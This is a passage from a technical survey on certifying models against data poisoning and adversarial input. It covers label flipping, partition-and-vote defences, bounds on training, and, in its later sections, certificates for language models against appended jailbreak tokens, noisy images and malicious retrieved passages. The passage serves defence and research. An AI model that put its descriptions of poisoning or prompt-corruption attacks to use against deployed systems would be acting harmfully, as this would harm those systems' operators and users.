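In the two-label example, if both labels may now be wrong by up to 1, we can write them as 3 + e₁ and 4 + e₂, where each e lies between −1 and 1. The coefficients become 7 + e₁ + e₂ and −2 − 2e₁ + e₂, and the prediction is their sum, 5 − e₁ + 2e₂. Its exact range is 2 to 8. A box would give 0 to 10, because a box leaves out the fact that both coefficients depend on the same errors. A set described by linear expressions of this kind is called a zonotope.

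When features are uncertain, training multiplies symbols together, and the expressions soon become unmanageable. Zorro replaces the products with new symbols that cover at least the same range. This keeps the result sound but makes it wider than necessary.

Zhu and colleagues tested Zorro on two small datasets, one on the fuel consumption of 392 cars and one on the medical insurance charges of 1,338 people. When the labels were uncertain, Zorro certified every prediction even at the larger error sizes, where the box method failed on most. But they did not compare it with the exact method of Meyer and colleagues, which already gives the true range when only labels are uncertain. Zorro's advance is that it also covers uncertain features. For errors of similar size, it certified fewer predictions when the cars' weights were uncertain than when the labels were.

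Zorro can also show whether a conclusion holds despite missing data. In one test, the usual remedy of filling the gaps with values from similar records gave a treatment effect the wrong sign. Zorro gives a range guaranteed to contain the coefficient that complete data would have produced, provided the missing values lie within the stated limits.

### Decision trees

A decision tree applies a series of checks to a record, such as whether an applicant's test score is above 3, and predicts the most common label among the training records with the same results. In 2021, Meyer and colleagues built Antidote-P, a certifier for such trees, by extending an earlier tool that could handle only fake records. An analyst can specify that some records may be missing, that some may be fake, that some labels may be flipped, or some combination of these. The analyst can also limit each suspicion to one group,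 such as women with a negative label.

In their example, the company accepted four of the five applicants who scored above 3, so the tree accepts new applicants who score above 3. The table shows how a single error could change the 80% acceptance rate.

| Possible error | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| One missing record | 4/6 = 67% | 5/6 = 83% |
| One flipped label | 3/5 = 60% | 5/5 = 100% |
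| One fake record | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |

All the rates stay above one half, so the decision doesn't change as long as the tree uses the same split. Flipping two labels could lower the rate to 40% and reverse the decision.

Errors can also change which question the tree uses to split the data. The training algorithm gives each question a score, which is lower when the question separates the labels more cleanly, and chooses the question with the lowest score. Antidote-P calculates the lowest and highest possible score of every question, using the same interval arithmetic as interval bound propagation. It keeps each question that might have the lowest score in some version of the data. If all of them lead to the same label for the new input, it certifies the prediction. If not, the result is inconclusive, because the intervals can be wider than the true range.

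Certification rates for flipped labels varied widely:

| Dataset | Questions per input | 0.1% of labels flipped | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug Consumption | 1 | 94.5% | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.1% | 7.1% |
| COMPAS | 1 | 71.5% | 47.8% | 20.6% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| Adult Income | 2 | 72.9% | 70.2% | 34.8% | out of memory | out of memory |

Missing records are less of a problem for certification. With up to 1% of records missing, Antidote-P still certified 85.1% of predictions on the Drug Consumption dataset, even though there can be infinitely many ways to fill in a missing record.

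Seven of the experiments failed because they needed more than 96 GB of memory. All seven used Adult Income, an older dataset of 32,561 training records, with error rates of 0.7% or 1%. Certifying one person took 0.6 seconds with 0.1% of labels flipped, 810 seconds and 9.7 GB with 0.4%, and 5,200 seconds and 60 GB with 0.6%. At 0.4%, certifying 1,000 people would take one processor more than nine days. The exact method for linear regression took 45 seconds for 1,000 people on a dataset of similar size.

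Checks on the other two datasets usually took less than a tenth of a second per input. These datasets have 219 and 53 distinct feature values, compared with 22,100 in Adult Income, and each value adds a possible question. Their trees also had only one question each.

Deeper trees lower the certification rate because the certifier has to allow for the possibility that all the errors fall in the branch the input follows. With 0.2% of labels flipped, the rate on the Drug Consumption dataset fell from 94.5% for trees one question deep to 55.9% for two and 4.5% for three. Commercial systems often combine hundreds of deeper trees, which looks well beyond what this method can certify.

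Many of the uncertified predictions may be robust. Meyer and colleagues looked for counterexamples by making 10,000 random changes to the COMPAS labels and retraining the tree each time. With 1% of labels flipped, they found counterexamples for 15 of 100 test inputs. Antidote-P certifies only 3% of predictions at that level, so about 82% remain undecided. Random changes are a weak attack, so a more deliberate search would probably find more.

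### Finding labels to recheck

When the exact method for linear regression fails to certify a prediction, it returns a short list of the labels that would change the prediction. An analyst can check these against the original records, remove any correct labels from the doubtful set, and run the certifier again. In the two-label example, confirming the second label narrows the range from 3–7 to 4–6, so the prediction passes with a tolerance of 1.5. Checking a few influential labels could therefore be enough to certify a prediction, without cleaning the whole dataset.

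The list is specific to the training method. Meyer and colleagues retrained a logistic regression, another common linear classifier, using the smallest sets of labels that reversed a least-squares prediction. The prediction changed for 18% of the digits and only 4% of the Income inputs. With larger sets, containing 5% of the labels, it changed for 98% of the digits but still only 5% of the Income inputs. A team that uses logistic regression on income data would learn little from a list made for least squares.

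Certification rates can also point to groups for which the data are weak. With 0.4% of COMPAS labels flipped, Antidote-P certified predictions for 50.4% of White women, 38.8% of White men and no Black defendants. The tree's best question was the same for every group, but it separated the labels less cleanly for Black defendants. With 3% of labels flipped, random testing also found counterexamples for a larger share of Black defendants (50% of women and 37% of men) than White defendants (29% of women and 27% of men). The gap in certification rates is therefore unlikely to come only from Antidote-P's loose intervals.

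However, a gap does not show what is wrong with the data. Black people made up 51.4% of the COMPAS records used for linear regression, so a shortage of records cannot explain their lower rates there. When Meyer and colleagues balanced the numbers of Black and White defendants, the rate for White defendants rose and the rate for Black defendants stayed the same. A gap that appears with one model may also almost disappear with another. In the linear model with 1% of labels wrong, the rates were 71.9% for Black defendants and 73.0% for White defendants.

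Certification rates also depend on which errors the analyst assumes. If the analyst assumes that some Black defendants wrongly received a positive label, Antidote-P certifies 32.9% of White defendants and no Black defendants once the error rate reaches 1.1%. If the analyst assumes that some White defendants wrongly received a negative label, the gap nearly disappears. A team that reports certification rates by group should therefore also report its assumptions, and preferably test more than one set of them.

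When an individual prediction fails, Meyer and colleagues suggest giving the person the most favourable outcome in the range as an alternative to abstaining. They note that this rarely works when the model allocates something scarce. For example, a lender with a fixed budget could not approve everyone whose result was in doubt.

### Estimating influence without a proof

Larger models require methods that estimate the effect of training records without proving anything. The best known are influence functions, which Koh and Liang applied to modern machine learning in 2017. They estimate how the loss on a new input would change if one training record counted slightly more:

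influence of record i ≈ −gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ.

Here g measures how the loss on the new input changes with the model's parameters, gᵢ measures the same for training record i, and H measures the curvature of the training loss. Calculating this exactly is impractical for a large network, but approximations can be used to rank training records even for language models with billions of parameters.

In linear regression, an error in a label changes the prediction by exactly the weight zᵢ times the error, however large the error is. In a neural network, the formula holds only for small changes near the current parameters. Changing hundreds of labels could make training produce quite different parameters, and the sum of the estimated effects might no longer match the actual change in the prediction.

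The ranking is still useful for debugging. A team can correct the most influential suspicious records, retrain once and see whether the prediction changes. If it changes, the team has a counterexample to robustness and an upper limit on the number of errors needed to change the prediction. If it doesn't, correcting a different set of records might still change it.

In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) also seek a lower limit on the number of label changes needed to produce a chosen prediction. They assume the attacker knows the model is a linear classifier but not how the victim trains it. Finding the exact minimum is then NP-complete, whereas the corresponding problem is easy with the least-squares formula. Their tool, RobustRange, splits the training data into small parts, solves each part exactly and adds up the answers.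 The total cannot exceed the true minimum, because any solution for the whole dataset must also work on each part. A separate training procedure gives the upper limit.

In one example, changing two of the thousands of training labels made a linear classifier read a handwritten 0 as a 4. Gupta and colleagues suggest that people could use lists of such labels to contest decisions by showing that one of the labels was wrong.

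Their lower limit is not a certificate for most real systems, though, because it covers only classifiers that fit every altered training label. Practical training methods usually accept some mistakes, so they might change a prediction after fewer label changes than the lower limit.

The exact method can cover part of a neural network. Meyer and colleagues point out that many networks consist of an encoder, which turns the input into a list of features, followed by a linear layer. A team that trusts the encoder and trains only the last layer by least squares can certify that layer against errors in its labels. Certifying the training of a whole network requires other methods, and two papers from 2026 pursue exact methods for this: *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* and *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer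 Programming*.

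## Experiments on neural networks trained with possibly poisoned data

The exact method for linear regression works because each training label adds a fixed amount to the prediction. Neural networks have no such formula. Training changes their parameters in many small steps:

new parameters = old parameters − α × average gradient over a batch of records.

Here α is the learning rate, and a record's gradient measures how its loss changes with the parameters. It depends on the current parameters as well as on the record. If an attacker changes one label in the first batch, the parameters differ after the first step, so every clean record in the second batch has a different gradient, and the difference carries on to the end of training. A certifier therefore can't calculate each error's effect separately and add up the results.

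Some researchers change the training so that each record can influence only a small part of the system. Others keep ordinary training and calculate limits on the model it could produce.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, trained many networks on separate parts of the data and let them vote. The method, known as DPA, works as follows:

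1. Calculate a whole number from each training record by a fixed rule, such as adding up its pixel values. Divide it by k, the number of parts. The remainder decides which part the record joins.
2. Sort the records in each part and fix the random seed, so that the same part always produces the same network.
3. Train one network on each part.
4. For a new input, return the label with the most votes. If two labels tie, return the one with the lower number in the list of labels.

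The rule in step 1 uses only the record itself, so inserting or deleting one record changes the contents of exactly one part. The other parts produce the same networks as before, and those networks cast the same votes. At worst, the affected network moves its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which narrows the gap between them by two. An attacker who inserts or deletes r records can therefore narrow the gap by at most 2r. The certified number of records is

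(winner's votes − runner-up's votes − t) ÷ 2, rounded down,

where t is 0 if the winner has the lower number and would win a tie, and 1 otherwise. The certifier repeats the calculation for every rival label and keeps the lowest result.

Suppose 34 of 50 networks vote for "car", 10 for "truck" and 6 for other labels, and ties go to "car" because it has the lower label number. The gap is 24 votes, so the certified number is 12. Twelve changes could at worst produce a tie at 22 votes each, which "car" would win, but a thirteenth could make it lose by 21 to 23. If "truck" had the 34 votes and "car" the 10, twelve changes could make "truck" lose on a tie, so the certified number would be 11.

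Editing a record counts as a deletion and an insertion, because the edited version may join a different part. A guarantee against 12 changes therefore covers only six edited records. It also holds for data that is already poisoned, so if an attacker inserted up to 12 of the records, training on the clean dataset would have given the same answer.

### Costs and results on CIFAR-10

Each record trains only one network, so a pass through all the parts processes no more records than ordinary training does. But each network adds some fixed overhead, and the operator has to store all k networks and run them all for each prediction. The operator can then compute the certificate from the vote count alone.

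The larger drawback is lower accuracy, because splitting CIFAR-10's 50,000 training pictures into 50 parts leaves each network only about 1,000 to train on. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results, with total training times calculated from their minutes per network on one graphics card.

| Possible tampering | Networks | Accuracy of one network | Accuracy of the vote | Changes certified for half the test pictures | Training time |
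|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any record | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 | 1.2 hours |
| Any record | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 | 2.4 hours |
| Any record | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none | 5.0 hours |
| Labels only | 50 | 89.1% | 90.9% | 25 | 0.8 hours |
| Labels only | 250 | 86.3% | 90.3% | 124 | 1.8 hours |
| Labels only | 1,000 | 75.8% | 89.0% | 392 | 5.5 hours |

Using more networks allows a larger gap in the vote, but the networks also agree less often because each is trained on fewer pictures. When any record may be poisoned, 50 networks do better than 250, but they still tolerate only 9 changes, or 0.02% of the dataset.

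The results are much better when only the labels are in doubt, as when a company trusts its photographs but not the people who labeled them. One network can then learn useful features from all the pictures without their labels. The voting models share those features, and each trains on a separate part of the labels. A wrong label affects only one part, so each flipped label counts as a single change. The training times exclude the feature learning, which is needed only once.

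### A million training pictures

Wang and Feizi (2023), in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested DPA on the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. They made the networks narrower as they used more of them. In most layers, computation grows with the square of the width, so k networks with their width divided by √k should need about as much computation as one full-width network.

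| Networks | Accuracy | Most changes a unanimous vote can certify | Training time | Time to classify 50,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0 | 5.3 hours | 14 s |
| 3 | 35.9% | 1 | 3.7 hours | 27 s |
| 7 | 26.0% | 3 | 3.0 hours | 45 s |
| 16 | 18.3% | 8 | 2.9 hours | 78 s |

Training became faster, and prediction with 16 networks took only about six times as long as with one. Prediction still took longer because the final layer, which scores 1,000 classes, shrinks more slowly than the others. Computing time is therefore a minor obstacle here, but the loss of accuracy is serious. Using 16 networks instead of one lowers accuracy by 34 points and protects against at most eight changes.

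Accuracy falls less on easier tasks. When Wang and Feizi counted an answer as correct if the true class was among the top 100, accuracy fell from 97.0% to 83.2% with 16 networks. They suggest estimating how many networks a dataset can support by dividing its size by the number of records needed to train one acceptable network. A team can find how many records one network needs by training a single network on a small fraction of the data.

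That ratio may be close to the limit for any method. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if the conjecture is true, DPA with the most data-efficient networks is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

### Getting more from the vote

Later methods are designed to certify more changes with the same number of parts. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) introduced Finite Aggregation, which uses overlapping parts. It trains d times as many networks as DPA and uses each record to train d of them.

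*Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) instead changes how the votes are counted. In the 34-to-10 example, DPA does not use the six networks that voted for other labels. In a run-off, every network's vote goes to whichever of the top two labels it scores higher. If all six score "car" higher, the gap grows from 24 to 30, and the certified number can rise from 12 to as much as 15. The certifier also has to rule out attacks on the first round, such as one that puts a different rival in the run-off.

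The run-off needs no extra training. On CIFAR-10 with 250 parts, training took about 3 hours for DPA with a run-off and 47.3 hours for Finite Aggregation with d = 16, which uses 4,000 networks. The next table shows certified accuracy with 50 parts and d = 16, which means 800 networks in each case. The method in the last row trains 16 networks with different seeds on each part and averages their scores before the vote.

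| Method | 5 changes | 10 changes | 15 changes | 20 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite Aggregation | 60.6% | 48.9% | 34.6% | 19.9% |
| Finite Aggregation with run-off | 61.7% | 51.2% | 37.1% | 22.1% |
| 16 networks per part with run-off | 61.9% | 52.7% | 41.5% | 27.5% |

Rezaei and colleagues also report a gain of 27 points over Finite Aggregation, but it comes from one configuration with 32 networks per part. In that case, doubling the number of networks per part raises certified accuracy at 20 changes from 27.5% to 47.6%. The same doubling changed the results by less than half a point in their other comparisons, so the gains of 1 to 8 points in the table are a safer guide.

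DPA also assumes that a single change is enough to flip any network's vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* replaces this assumption with a calculation of how many label flips each network can withstand. A second calculation finds the smallest set of flips that would change the majority.

The first calculation is practical for infinitely wide networks. Training one with a squared-error loss gives the same predictions as kernel regression, where each prediction is again a weighted sum of the training labels. On CIFAR-10, half of the correctly classified pictures were certified against 219 flips with 10 parts and 173 flips with 1,000 parts.

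The paper cites this as evidence against splitting the data into very many parts, but the comparison applies to models with a strong penalty on complexity, and more parts helped when the penalty was weak. Levine and Feizi had also certified 392 flips with 1,000 parts for half of all test pictures, a stricter measure. The CIFAR-10 network in the newer paper has no nonlinear step after the feature extractor, so it is effectively a linear model of the extracted features. The certificate is only approximate for networks of finite width.

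### Smoothing over the training labels

Rosenfeld, Winston and Ravikumar (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, applied smoothing to the training labels. The direct method is to flip each label at random with a fixed probability, train a model on the result, and repeat this many times to take a vote, so each vote requires a training run. Rosenfeld and colleagues avoid this by using linear classifiers on top of fixed features, for which they can calculate a bound on the outcome without sampling. The certificate therefore has no sampling error, and it takes little more time than an ordinary prediction.

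The smoothed classifier certifies fewer label flips than Deep Partition Aggregation (DPA). Levine and Feizi report that, for half the CIFAR-10 test pictures, the smoothed classifier certifies against 175 flips and DPA, their own method, against 392. On MNIST's handwritten digits, the smoothed classifier was less than 60% accurate, while DPA's vote of 3,000 networks was 93.9% accurate and certified half the pictures against 645 flips.

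Smoothing over the training pictures themselves is harder still. Levine and Feizi describe a 2020 method by Weber and colleagues that trains every model on a noisy copy of the whole dataset. On 13,007 pictures of digits, its largest certificate allowed a total ℓ2 change of 2 pixels across all the pictures.

### Bounding every parameter that training could reach

A company may not want to replace its network with hundreds of smaller ones. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, certify a single network by keeping a lower and an upper limit on each parameter throughout training. Both limits start at the parameter's initial value. For each batch, the certifier then does the following:

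1. Find the lowest and highest gradient each record could have, given the current limits on the parameters.
2. Find how much further tampering with that record could move its gradient.
3. For each parameter, assume that the attacker has chosen the n records with the largest effect.
4. Move the lower limit using the highest possible average gradient, and the upper limit using the lowest.

After training, the certifier passes the new input through the network with every parameter represented as an interval. If the predicted label has the highest score throughout these intervals, no permitted tampering could have changed the prediction. The interval operations take at most about four times as long as ordinary ones, so each certificate takes far less time than running hundreds of networks.

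The limits move further apart with every step. To illustrate, suppose a model has a single parameter θ and predicts θ for every input, all ten training labels are 1, and an attacker may change one of them by up to 1. The average label is then between 0.9 and 1.1. If the loss is half the squared error, the average gradient is θ minus the average label. With a learning rate of 0.1, each real training step moves θ a tenth of the way towards the average label, so the possible values of θ are never more than 0.2 apart.

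The interval method uses

new lower limit = lower − 0.1 × (upper − 0.9),

new upper limit = upper − 0.1 × (lower − 1.1).

Subtracting the first line from the second shows that each step multiplies the width by 1.1 and adds 0.02.

| Training steps | True width | Calculated width |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 23.3 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2,756 |

Like interval bounds on neurons, the calculation combines values that cannot occur together, in this case the highest and lowest θ. With one wrong label in a batch of 100, all the widths would be ten times smaller but would grow at the same rate. This is consistent with Sosnin and colleagues' finding that useful guarantees often require larger batches or fewer passes through the data than usual. Wider and deeper networks also gave looser guarantees.

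### Model sizes and running times

The 2024 experiments used small networks, or only the last layers of somewhat larger ones. Times are for one training step.

| Task | Trained part | Tampering tested | Ordinary step | Step with bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | One hidden layer of 50 neurons | Small changes to as many as all 10,000 records in a batch | 0.12 s | 0.25 s |
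| Handwritten digits | A classifier using 32 features | Flipped labels | 1.1 s | 1.6 s |
| Retina scans | Final dense layers, after two fixed convolutional layers | Up to 600 of 6,000 records in a batch | 0.10 s | 0.96 s |
| Steering angles | Final dense layers, with 100, 50 and 10 neurons | For example, 300 labels in a batch, each by up to 0.01 | 42 s | 53 s |

Sosnin and colleagues say the method typically takes less than twice as long as ordinary training. This is roughly true for three tasks, but the retina network took almost ten times as long to train.

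The team first trained the network on retina scans of healthy eyes and two diseases, then added scans of a third disease that might be poisoned. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's until about 600 labels in each batch, a fifth of the new scans, could be wrong. If the attacker could also alter the scans, by 0.02 per value, about 500 altered scans were enough to remove the benefit.

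These figures count tampered records per batch. A limit of 600 per batch also covers an attacker who has tampered with 600 records in the whole dataset, but the calculation is pessimistic in that case because it assumes 600 bad records in every batch. If the attacker can insert arbitrary records, the developers also have to cap each record's gradient during training, which can lower accuracy.

On handwritten digits with flipped labels, DPA gave stronger guarantees at every level of tampering, but it took much longer. *Abstract Gradient Training*, a 2025 follow-up by Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, puts the time at a few seconds for its own bounds and about 20 hours for DPA's 3,000 networks. Levine and Feizi's own timings for the label-only version of DPA come to 8 hours, which is still far longer.

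The follow-up also tested slower methods that give tighter limits, on a model with 10 parameters trained for 14 steps on 128 records, one of which might have the wrong label.

| Method | Total width of the 10 ranges | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 339.7 | 2.2 s |
| Exact solver, one step at a time | 198.5 | 290 s |
| Linear approximation, all steps together | 207.7 | 157 s |
| Exact solver, all steps together | 15.3 | 3,240 s |

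Solving each step exactly removes less than half of the excess width, because the solver still passes a separate range for each parameter to the next step and loses the relationships between parameters. Solving all 14 steps together gives the true limits but takes almost an hour. For this tiny problem, flipping each label in turn and retraining would need only 128 short runs. The exact solver would be more useful when many labels may be wrong, but like other exact methods, it can become impractical on larger problems.

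### The largest models certified

Voting has scaled much further than parameter bounds, mainly through fine-tuning, which adapts an existing model with a small amount of new data. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) split 50,000 examples of software-tool use into 500 parts. They fine-tuned a language model with one billion parameters on each part using LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training and testing all 500 models took less than two hours on one graphics card.

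For half the test requests, an attacker would need to make at least 249 changes to the fine-tuning data, about 0.5% of the examples, to make the vote choose a different valid tool call. If each edit counts as two changes, as in DPA, the guarantee covers 124 edited examples. The vote chose the correct tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning.

Each answer took 150 seconds on one card, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Running all the models in parallel could cut the delay to 0.3 seconds. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made answers about six times faster, but lowered accuracy to 54% and the median number of changes from 249 to 163.

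The largest individual model in these experiments had four billion parameters. Ghitu and Wicker trained 20 copies on separate parts of a dataset of human preferences between answers. They certified the first word or word fragment of the answer against one change for 91.8% of prompts and against nine changes for 22.5%. A run-off raised the figure for nine changes to 53.9%.

Both certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the voters start from the same pretrained model, so an attacker who poisoned that model's training data could influence every vote.

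## Trials of certification on language models

Certificates for training data do not cover the text that users and websites supply once a language model is in use. Robustness is harder to certify for text than for images, and researchers have so far certified only narrow results, such as whether a prompt is harmful or which word comes next. Most of their methods run a model many times per request.

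### What changes with text

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and writes its answer one token at a time. An attacker can insert, delete or replace a token, but cannot change it slightly the way one can change the brightness of a pixel. GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so there are about 10^94 ways to add 20 tokens to the end of a prompt. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only query the model would, in the worst case, have to try every permitted text.

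Small edits can also change the correct answer. Deleting "not" from "how not to start a fire" reverses the request, so a model shouldn't treat the two versions alike. A certificate makes more sense where an edit shouldn't change the answer, as when someone adds irrelevant text to a harmful request.

Language model output is also hard to certify because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. A vote that counted each wording as a separate label would rarely produce a majority. Researchers therefore certify a verdict of harmful or harmless, a short answer, a command from a fixed list, or a single next token. None of these certificates proves that a free-form answer is true or safe.

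Each vote also requires more computation. A 300-token answer takes about 300 forward passes, so the 100,000 votes typically used for images would take about 30 million passes per request.

### Checking shortened versions of a prompt

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposed an early method called erase-and-check. It runs a safety filter on the prompt and on every shortened version that can be made by deleting tokens in a permitted way. If the filter flags any of these, the system treats the prompt as harmful.

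Suppose the filter recognises a 15-token request as harmful, and someone adds eight tokens to the end. Deleting the last eight tokens restores the original request, which the filter flags. The same argument covers every possible addition up to the maximum length d, so nobody has to try the additions one by one. The number of checks depends on where the extra tokens may be. For a received prompt of n tokens:

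| Permitted addition | Number of checks | With n = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Up to d tokens at the end | d + 1 | 21 for d = 20 |
| One block of up to d tokens anywhere | nd − d(d − 1)/2 + 1 | 3,811 for d = 20 |
| Up to d separate tokens anywhere | 1 + n + n(n − 1)/2 + …, one term for each number of deletions from 0 to d | 1.33 million for d = 3, 85 billion for d = 6 |

A block of j tokens can start in n − j + 1 places, and adding these up for every j from 1 to d gives the formula for one block, nd − d(d − 1)/2. Separate tokens require many more checks because the filter has to test every combination of positions. Doubling the prompt's length roughly doubles the checks for one block, but multiplies them by about eight for three separate tokens.

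Certified accuracy on harmful prompts equals the filter's accuracy on the original prompts, for any d. It was 92% with the language model Llama 2 as the filter and 100% on 120 test prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. The guarantee doesn't cover a harmful request that the filter misses in its original form, or a reworded one.

The certificate doesn't protect harmless prompts from false alarms, and every extra check adds another chance of one. If each check had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, 3,811 checks would wrongly flag 32% of harmless prompts. In practice the checks are far from independent, and with DistilBERT the system still accepted 98% of harmless prompts when it deleted blocks of up to 30 tokens. With Llama 2, accuracy fell faster as the number of checks grew.

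DistilBERT took 0.30 seconds per prompt on an A100 graphics card when the deleted tokens formed one block of up to 20. When they were separate, it took 0.32 seconds for two deletions, 4.59 for four and 28.11 for six. These times are consistent with prompts of only about 15 tokens and roughly 2.5 milliseconds per check. At that speed, a 200-token prompt would take almost 10 seconds for one block and nearly an hour for three separate tokens. Kumar and colleagues also tested faster versions that check only some of the shortened prompts and provide no certificate. One detected more than 90% of prompts altered by a known attack in under 0.03 seconds.

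### Voting on noisy copies of a picture

Many chat models also accept pictures, and the ordinary smoothing procedure still works on those. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) keeps the text prompt fixed, adds noise to the picture, and collects one answer for each noisy copy. A second language model labels each answer as harmful or harmless, and a vote over these labels gives a certified radius for the picture.

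The judge could instead group answers that mean the same thing. That can take many more calls, because it may have to compare each new answer with every earlier group. If 100 answers all differed, the judge would make 4,950 comparisons.

The judge also makes mistakes. If it mislabels a share e of the answers, and q is the lower bound on the share it labels harmless, the corrected bound is

p = (q − e) ÷ (1 − 2e).

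With q = 0.90 and e = 0.05, p is 0.94. Seferis and colleagues prove that q is a safe bound when e is unknown but below one half. However, their proof assumes that the judge is equally likely to err in either direction. If the judge missed 30% of harmful answers but never flagged a harmless one, a model that gave harmless answers to only half the noisy copies would receive 65% harmless votes, and the certificate would overstate its robustness. The radius would still be valid for the judge's verdict, but not for whether the answers are harmless.

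The experiments tested the open model LLaVA 1.6 on prompts it should refuse, with Gemma 2 as the judge. With 100 copies, the average radius was about 60% of the radius with 1,000 copies and half the radius with 10,000. Certified accuracy was about 10% lower than with 1,000 copies and about 15% lower than with 10,000. Seferis and colleagues say that using 100 to 1,000 times fewer copies causes minimal loss. That seems fair for 1,000 copies instead of 100,000, but not for 100 copies, where the average radius is half of what 10,000 copies give.

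On four A100 cards, the system took about 1.6 seconds for up to 50 copies, 2.8 seconds for 100 and 38 seconds for 1,000. The time hardly grew at first because the cards can process many copies at once. A busy service would already be using that capacity for other customers, so the copies would still add to its costs.

At the noise level used here, even a unanimous vote of 100 noisy copies certifies an ℓ2 radius of only 0.75, or 191 brightness levels if pixel values run from 0 to 1. Changing every value in a 336-by-336-pixel picture by 8 levels is an ℓ2 distance of about 4,700 levels, far outside the guarantee. The certificate also covers only the majority verdict, so if 20% of the noisy copies produce harmful answers, the operator still has to make sure that the user doesn't receive one of them.

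Seferis and colleagues leave changes to the words of a prompt for future work, because text has no direct equivalent of Gaussian noise. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) instead proposes deleting random parts of the user's query while leaving the operator's instructions intact. A majority vote over many such copies can then give a guarantee. Suppose each copy keeps each word with a probability of 10%. Five altered words are all deleted from 0.9^5, or 59%, of the copies, so they can affect at most 41% of the votes. They therefore cannot overturn a verdict with more than 91% of the votes, but the model has to reach that level of agreement from about a tenth of the query in each copy.

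### Separating retrieved documents

Many chat services search the web or a company's files and give the model the passages they find, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. One malicious passage can change the answer. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) presents RobustRAG, a system that has the model answer the question separately for each passage, then combines the answers. This limits the influence of a malicious passage, much as partition-and-vote training limits the influence of a bad training record.

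For multiple-choice questions, it takes a vote among the retrieved passages. Suppose the search returns ten passages and an attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked. If the winning answer leads by more than one vote among the nine original passages that remain, the inserted passage cannot change the result.

For longer answers, RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and prompts the model to write a final answer from them. One bad passage can raise a keyword's count by at most one. The certifier can therefore determine which keywords will always be kept and which never can be, and it generates a final answer for every combination of the few uncertain keywords. It does not attempt more than 15 uncertain keywords, since 15 already require 32,768 answers. A second version adds up the probabilities that the separate runs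 give to each next token. When the top token's lead is too small, this version can use the token the model would choose without any passages.

| Task | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy with one bad passage in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions on recent news | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answers on recent news | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answers from Natural Questions | 53–62% | 26–36% |

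The ranges cover two seven-billion-parameter models and both ways of combining answers. Each figure comes from only 100 questions, so a certified accuracy of 38% has a margin of error of almost 10 points. Without an attack, accuracy was mostly close to the undefended system's. Certified accuracy fell as the number of bad passages rose, and reached zero when five of the ten were bad.

RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval on one A100 card. It makes ten separate calls, but each includes only one passage.

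The certifier needs the correct answer and an untampered set of passages, so it can test the system before release but cannot certify a live reply. A limited live check seems possible for multiple-choice questions. If the winning answer leads by at least three votes among the ten passages received, replacing any one passage could not have changed the result.

Later defences offer different guarantees. *PRA-RAG* (2026) certifies a limit on how far bad passages can shift the combined meaning of the retrieved text. With 20% of passages poisoned, it kept accuracy at 68% in one test and reduced the attack's success rate to 1%. *RAGSentinel* (2026) filters out suspicious documents before the model reads them. Its guarantee assumes that most of the documents are clean and that the attacker has no access to the filtering model.

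### The cost of one chat request

Suppose a user sends a 200-token message and receives a 300-token answer, so an ordinary request uses 500 tokens. An attached picture adds 600 tokens, and ten retrieved passages add 200 each. The judge processes 350 tokens per verdict, and RobustRAG's final call includes 100 tokens of keywords.

| Protection against | Model calls | Tokens processed | Multiple of the same request without protection |
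|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens added at the end | 21 checks, 1 answer | 4,490 | 9 |
| One added block of up to 20 tokens | 3,811 checks, 1 answer | 723,000 | 1,450 |
| Three separate added tokens | 1.33 million checks, 1 answer | 263 million | 525,000 |
| Small changes to a picture | 100 answers, 100 verdicts | 145,000 | 132 |
| One bad passage in ten | 10 answers, 1 final answer | 7,600 | 3 |

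The first three rows assume that the chat model also does the checking. A filter with 1% as many parameters would reduce the multiples to about 1.1, 15 and 5,300. DistilBERT, with 66 million parameters, is about 1% the size of a seven-billion-parameter model.

At $1 per million tokens, a million picture requests a day would cost $145,000 with 100 votes each, compared with $1,100 without voting. Users would also see none of the answer until the vote finished, whereas chat services usually display each word as the model writes it. Protection against added endings or a single bad passage looks affordable for an ordinary chat service. Voting on picture requests would make sense only where a mistake is very expensive.

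### Verifying a transformer directly

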